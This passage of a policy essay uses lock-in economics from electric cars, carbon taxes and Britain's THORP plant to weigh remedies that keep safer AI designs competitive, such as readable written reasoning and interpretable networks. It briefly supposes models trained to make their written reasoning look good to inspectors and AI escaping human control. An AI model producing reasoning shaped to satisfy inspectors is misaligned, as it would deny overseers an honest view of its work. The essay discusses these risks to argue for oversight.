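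A promise by one company is also vulnerable to competition. If looping gave a rival better answers at the same price, OpenAI would have to drop its limit or risk losing customers. In the days after the report about Astra, two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, called for the leading companies to commit jointly against models that reason mainly in internal numbers. Each company would risk much less business than by acting alone, since none of them would lose customers to the others. The commitment would also have to specify how much looping is too much, because every transformer already does some of its computation without words.

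## What could keep safer designs in contention

A joint promise to keep reasoning readable would protect a safety feature that AI models already have. Reviving a design that has fallen far behind is harder but possible. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, and *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) uses them to study how an industry might move away from an established technology. It discusses six ways this could happen: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, technological breakthroughs, changes in taste, niche markets and new scientific results.

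They were fairly pessimistic about a quick switch to electric cars, which also need supporting industries and infrastructure. Their best hope was that regulation would create enough niche markets for growth to become self-sustaining. They thought the electric car might then become a visible part of the market.

### How the electric car came back

The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that a quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were electric, but that only about 5 percent of all cars on the road are.

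The decisive breakthrough in batteries for cars came from outside the car industry. In a 2024 study of carmakers' switch from hydrogen fuel cells to batteries, Dugoua and Dumas found that governments had paid for research on both since the early 1990s. In the 2000s carmakers mostly worked on fuel cells, but huge sales of phones and laptops paid for better lithium-ion batteries and factories to make them. Around 2008 carmakers' patents shifted towards batteries, and from about 2010 governments in the main markets supported battery cars with charging points.

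Until then, every carmaker had a reason to wait. Carmakers across the world shared suppliers and markets, so none wanted to build hydrogen cars if the others were going to choose batteries, or the reverse. Two decades of research had produced almost nothing that people could buy.

Policy still affects electric car sales, even now that the cars are good. The IEA reports that European sales rose by more than 30 percent in 2025 after the European Union tightened its carbon dioxide limits, while American sales dropped at the end of the year when tax credits ended. In China, 70 percent of the battery cars sold in 2025 were already cheaper than the average conventional car.

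This history should encourage supporters of safer AI designs, but it also suggests that research grants may not be enough. Batteries improved because people had other uses for them and were willing to buy them, much as video game players paid for the development of the chips that neural networks later needed.

### What changed carmakers' research

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) measured how fuel prices affected the direction of research. They studied 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which tend to be the valuable ones. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean" and those for internal combustion engines "dirty".

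Fuel prices changed differently from country to country, largely because of taxes. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each company, giving more weight to the countries where the company had sought patents before 1986, since companies seek patents where they expect to sell. They could then compare companies that faced different price changes in the same year.

A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Government spending on clean transport research had no significant effect, which surprised the researchers.

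A company's past patents also had a large effect. By their estimates, a company with twice the stock of dirty patents would produce about 47 percent more new dirty patents, but only 10 percent more clean ones. Twice the stock of clean patents was associated with about 24 percent more new clean ones. Companies also produced more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other companies were doing clean research.

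In simulations, Aghion and colleagues then found that the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide would bring that forward to 2020. The same rise had much less effect when they removed the effects of past research from the simulation. Path dependence therefore protects the leading technology at first, but helps the alternative once research has changed direction.

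The study is strong evidence that companies build on what they already know, but its evidence on fuel prices is a little weaker. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 1991 to 2005, they still found that higher fuel prices increased clean patents, but only when they used their preferred statistical method.

### When temporary support is enough

If early success makes a technology more likely to succeed later, a government might be able to support a safer technology for a while and then stop. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) works out when this is possible. In its model, researchers choose each year whether to improve clean or dirty technology. If the two are good substitutes, research goes to the one that is already ahead, because it has the larger market and more knowledge to build on.

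The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers move from one product to the other. If ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty product reduces its use, relative to the clean one, by about 3 percent. Temporary support can prevent disaster if

ε ≥ 1/(1 − α),

where α is the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production. If α is one third, ε must be at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a subsidy can still move all the researchers to clean technology, but dirty production keeps growing, partly because progress in the clean sector also makes the dirty sector's machines cheaper. The policy then has to be permanent.

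Suppose the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one, and whichever technology researchers work on improves by 10 percent a year. A subsidy that moves all the researchers to the clean technology closes the gap in 7.3 years. If the government waits three years, the gap grows and the subsidy has to last 10.3 years, so the two technologies become equally productive six years later than they would have without the delay. Waiting does more economic harm when the products are close substitutes, because work on the weaker one adds little to the economy until it catches up.

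Acemoglu and colleagues describe renewable energy as a close substitute for fossil fuel if people can store and transport it efficiently. An alternative such as less effective transport, which would permanently reduce energy use, would be a poor substitute.

Some safer AI designs would be close substitutes for less safe ones. A customer who wants software written would not care whether the network inside was readable if the price and quality were the same. An agent that has to wait for a person's approval at every step is a weaker substitute, more like the less effective transport, because much of its cost is the person's time, and more research on the agent would not remove that cost.

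The model also assumes that the clean technology can keep improving until it overtakes the dirty one. Gao and colleagues doubt that their sparse networks can do this, because part of the extra cost comes from the wiring a chip would need to run them. Temporary support therefore looks most promising for designs that are behind mainly because few people have worked on them. Designs that will always cost more need a lasting rule or buyers who keep paying for safety.

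The main proposals for AI target different parts of the lock-in argument:

| Remedy | What it would change | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | Neglected designs fall further behind | Taxpayers |
| Government purchasing | Buyers put speed and performance first | Taxpayers |
| Replaceable models | Switching later costs too much | Buyers |
| Charges for harm | Damage falls on outsiders | Developers |
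| Agreements | Companies that choose safety alone lose customers | Developers that sign |

### Research on neglected designs

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay based on Klinger and colleagues' study, recommends giving public researchers more money, computing and data, especially for methods outside deep learning. It also suggests new benchmarks that would show other methods' advantages, such as lower energy use.

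The essay relies on governments to counterbalance private investment, which would be difficult because that investment is enormous. But testing whether a safer design could compete would cost much less than competing. A government could pay for a safer model and an ordinary one at each of three training budgets: $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. The six models would cost $222 million to train, about 0.03 percent of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 and roughly what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. The government would have a good case for spending more if the performance gap narrowed as the budgets grew, and could stop if it didn't.

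Even a design with promising results could fail for lack of complementary technologies. Dugoua and Dumas attribute the failure of fuel cells to missing technologies for making and distributing hydrogen. A network that uses unusual operations may similarly need its own chips, training software and data, so a programme that funded only the network could produce good papers but no product.

Dugoua and Dumas also think that governments focused too much on fuel cells for cars and neglected uses such as shipping and machinery, where progress could have helped cars as well. Similarly, an interpretable network that is too expensive to be a general assistant might first be worth its cost in a hospital, or in a laboratory that tests explanation tools.

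### Government as an early customer

A government can also promise to buy safer designs. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that American agencies prefer interpretable AI, especially for high-stakes uses, and count a lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one costs $11 million. The interpretable system wins only if the agency adds more than $1 million to the opaque bid for the risk of not understanding it.

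Nobody knows how to set that figure. The memo acknowledges that agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, that such a ranking is currently difficult to define, and that standard measures may be premature. It also discusses ranking companies' interpretability "efforts", but a company could raise its rank by hiring a larger team to study the same opaque model. The extra research might be useful, but it would not give a new design its first customers.

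The memo also mentions advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets its conditions. The cost to the government depends heavily on how much more expensive the product is than its competitor at the start. Suppose an ordinary system does a task for $1, a safer one has done a million tasks at $3 each, and the safer system's cost per task falls by 20 percent every time its total number of tasks doubles. It reaches $1 after about 30 million tasks, and the government pays about $11 million to cover the cost above $1 per task. If the safer system starts at $100, the government pays about $770 billion, even if the ordinary system never improves.

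The 20 percent fall is an assumption, and American reactors did not get steadily cheaper. But under almost any such assumption, early purchases could keep a design like Steerling in contention much more easily than a network that costs 100 times as much to run, provided Steerling really performs close to ordinary models.

Other buyers can help if they care about safety. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) studied how buyers' environmental values and market competition affect clean research, using data on 7,060 car-industry companies in 25 countries. In their model, companies develop greener products partly to avoid competing only on price. An earlier version of the paper estimated that realistic increases in competition and environmental values could together boost clean research as much as a major increase in fuel prices. Competition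 between AI companies might therefore favour safer designs if customers value them and can recognise them. The second condition is harder to meet, because customers cannot see how a model reasons in the way they can see that a car has no exhaust pipe.

Established companies may also try to control an alternative that a government favours. *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) describes how US public policy strengthened Ovonic, a battery developer that hoped to dominate the new market for electric cars. General Motors and Toyota wanted both its batteries and control of the technology. A government that supports a small AI company could require it to license its design to others, so that a larger rival could not buy the company and shelve the work.

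### Keeping models replaceable

Buyers don't have to know which design is safest if they can easily switch to another later. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that armed forces treat replaceability as a core requirement when they buy AI. The paper's test is whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policies, withdrew its service or failed certification.

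In one proposed design, the buyer owns the software around the model. That software converts every model's output to a common format, assigns each task to a model, records what happened and sends serious decisions to a person. The buyer can also keep using an old version, return to it after a bad update or fall back on a simpler system.

Keeping a second model ready costs money before it saves any. Suppose it costs $2 million a year, and an unprepared switch would cost $50 million. The preparation pays for itself if the yearly chance of having to switch is above 4 percent. After the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, many buyers will probably think the chance is higher than that.

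Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design. Their aim also differs from that of most AI safety work, because they want the state, not the supplier, to decide what a model may do. Moving limits on the model into the buyer's software makes the model easier to replace, but it also lets the buyer remove those limits.

The common format could also carry evidence, confidence and requests for approval. If it has room only for an answer, buyers will go on choosing by the answer alone, and supplying reasons or a reliable probability will give a model no advantage. Wei and Shu already require that a person be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work. Using that step regularly would retain staff who know how to check a model, which would make it easier to move away from unattended agents later.

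Being able to replace an AI system is useful only if there is a better one to buy. An armed force that can quickly switch between five suppliers still has little choice of design if all five sell similar transformers.

### Charging developers for harm

The OECD essay suggests that governments penalise the harm deep-learning methods cause to others, perhaps in particular uses, to give developers a reason to look at alternatives. Fuel prices worked similarly in the car study. They made one kind of engine more expensive to use, and companies chose how to respond.

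A small charge can be enough when a company is already close to making the safer choice. In the earlier example, a developer would give up readable reasoning, worth $50 million a year to it and $500 million to other people, for a technique worth $60 million to it. If the developer had to pay 3 percent of the damage to others, or $15 million a year, readable reasoning would be worth $65 million to it, and the developer would keep it.

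Charges work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. A government could collect a fee for the risk in advance or require insurance, but somebody would then have to estimate the risk, which is much harder than measuring litres of fuel at a pump to tax them.

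The charge must also vary with the design. If every developer pays the same fee, a safer design gains nothing.

Companies may also respond by improving the design they already have. Aghion and colleagues classed patents that made combustion engines more efficient as "grey". They estimated that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was associated with about 8 percent fewer purely dirty patents, while the estimate for grey patents fell between those for clean and dirty ones. Monitors and explanation tools for ordinary AI models are like grey patents because they improve an existing design. If they reduce the harm cheaply, a government that cares about harm should not mind that the old design survived.

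Acemoglu and colleagues recommend using a charge and a research subsidy together. The charge reduces today's damage, and the subsidy changes what researchers work on. A government that used only a charge would have to set it higher than the damage justifies, because the charge would also have to redirect research.

### Standards that outlive their purpose

Regulators can require a safer method, but the requirement may keep that method in use after a better one appears. A rule that every model must write out its reasoning would be attractive today. If tools for reading a model's internal activity later became more reliable than the written reasoning, companies would still have to produce the text, and they might train models to make it look good to inspectors. Nuclear rules refined around light-water reactors create a similar obstacle for other reactor types.

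Europe's carbon dioxide limits avoid most of this problem because they restrict what cars emit and let carmakers choose the engine. An equivalent AI rule would require evidence that a system's operators can detect and stop certain failures, and let developers decide how to produce that evidence. Such a rule is harder to enforce than one about written reasoning because nobody has a simple measure of operators' ability to detect and stop failures. A rule about method may still be worth having for a few years, provided it expires unless regulators renew it.

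Weak standards can also leave the design unchanged. In the car study, limits on exhaust pollutants had no significant effect on clean or dirty patents, possibly because carmakers could meet the limits by adding better controls to the same engines. AI companies could likewise meet many safety rules by adding a filter to an existing model.

### Agreements and rivals abroad

Some safety measures, such as keeping a model's reasoning in text, are expensive only for a company that adopts them alone. Suppose a new way of reasoning without text is worth $60 million a year to the first company that uses it, but $45 million of that comes from customers it takes from rivals. The company also loses $50 million a year because its models become harder to investigate, so it gains $10 million overall. If all its rivals do the same, no company gains customers from the others. Each gets only the remaining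 $15 million benefit and still loses $50 million, which leaves it $35 million a year worse off than if none had switched.

All the companies would therefore gain from an agreement, but each would also gain from secretly breaking it. Outsiders cannot tell from a model's answers how much computation it does without text, so inspectors would need access to each company's systems. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on how to build their products.

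Governments could make a similar agreement. In *IAPS Researchers React*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's response to the White House's AI Action Plan, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien suggest that the United States and China might agree to preserve written reasoning in human language. Both countries have an interest in preventing AI systems from escaping human control, whichever of them is ahead. Checking a country's compliance would be even harder than checking a company's.

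One country's policies may be enough in some cases, even without a treaty. In a two-region version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer region alone could avert a global disaster if clean and dirty products were close enough substitutes. Electric cars are following a similar pattern. China made nearly three-quarters of those built in 2025, and the IEA reports that cheap Chinese imports have increased sales in many poorer countries. In Thailand, electric cars have cost about the same as conventional ones for two years.

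Rules can also reach foreign companies through their customers. The car study measured fuel prices in the markets where companies expected to sell, not only in their home countries. Similarly, if a large market set conditions for AI products, developers elsewhere would have to meet them or give up that market. These arguments fail for AI that a foreign army builds for itself, and for safer designs that always cost more.

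### The danger of acting late

The electric car is a discouraging precedent because it took more than 30 years to go from public research programmes to a quarter of new sales. AI companies can replace a model much faster than drivers replace their cars, but designing and testing a new kind of model still takes time. The Federation of American Scientists cites a projection that it could take five to ten years to reliably understand how AI models work internally, and a forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027.

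That favours measures that preserve something companies already have, such as readable written reasoning or staff who can check an agent's work. Keeping either one costs little compared with rebuilding it later. New designs are worth funding too, but mostly in case progress is slower than the forecasters expect.

### Backing the wrong design

Officials may choose badly. The US government spent years on a sodium-cooled breeder reactor that never reached the market. Private companies make the same kind of mistake, as carmakers did with fuel cells, but they usually lose their own money and leave room for a competitor.

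Dugoua and Dumas reject the common view that governments should be neutral between technologies and let the market choose, because neutrality left carmakers unsure which technology everyone else would adopt. Their argument is good for charging networks, which have to be built for one kind of car. It applies less to AI designs that can share the same chips and buildings. Nobody yet knows which safer design is best, so a government would do better to fund several small trials, and choose one only when a shared investment, such as a special chip, requires it.

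Even a design chosen late can be hard to abandon. William Walker's *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) examines THORP, a British plant built to separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Walker argues that large technologies need commitments from governments, customers and investors, because nobody would take the risk without them. But these commitments can also keep an inferior technology going long after people should have abandoned it, especially when close ties between producers and the state weaken markets and democratic control.

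Britain held a public inquiry into THORP, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, in 1977, when planners still expected fast reactors to need plutonium. The plant opened in the 1990s. According to Truthdig's *The U.K.’s Nuclear Dream Is Now Its Worst Nightmare*, the plant's state-owned builder promised £500 million of profit in the first ten years. The plant fell nearly 2,000 tons short of its 7,000-ton target for that decade and won no new contracts.

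In 2005 workers found a fractured pipe at THORP, and the plant shut down. The shutdown was an obvious opportunity to close it for good. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, according to a report by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for the site, not restarting would cost several hundred million pounds because of existing contracts. The authority's *Oxide fuel credible options* later set out a strategy to close THORP once it had completed those contracts, and the plant closed in 2018. *Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) traces its history back to 1974.

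A programme for safer AI could become locked into one design in the same way. If a government promised one developer 15 years of purchases and built data centres around its design, officials would have strong reasons to defend that design even after a better one appeared. An advance market commitment carries less of this risk because the government pays nothing until a product meets its conditions. The government could also limit the commitment to a few years, open it to any design that passes the same tests and agree the cost of cancelling before signing. Developers would ask for a higher price, since a promise that is easy to cancel is worth less to them.
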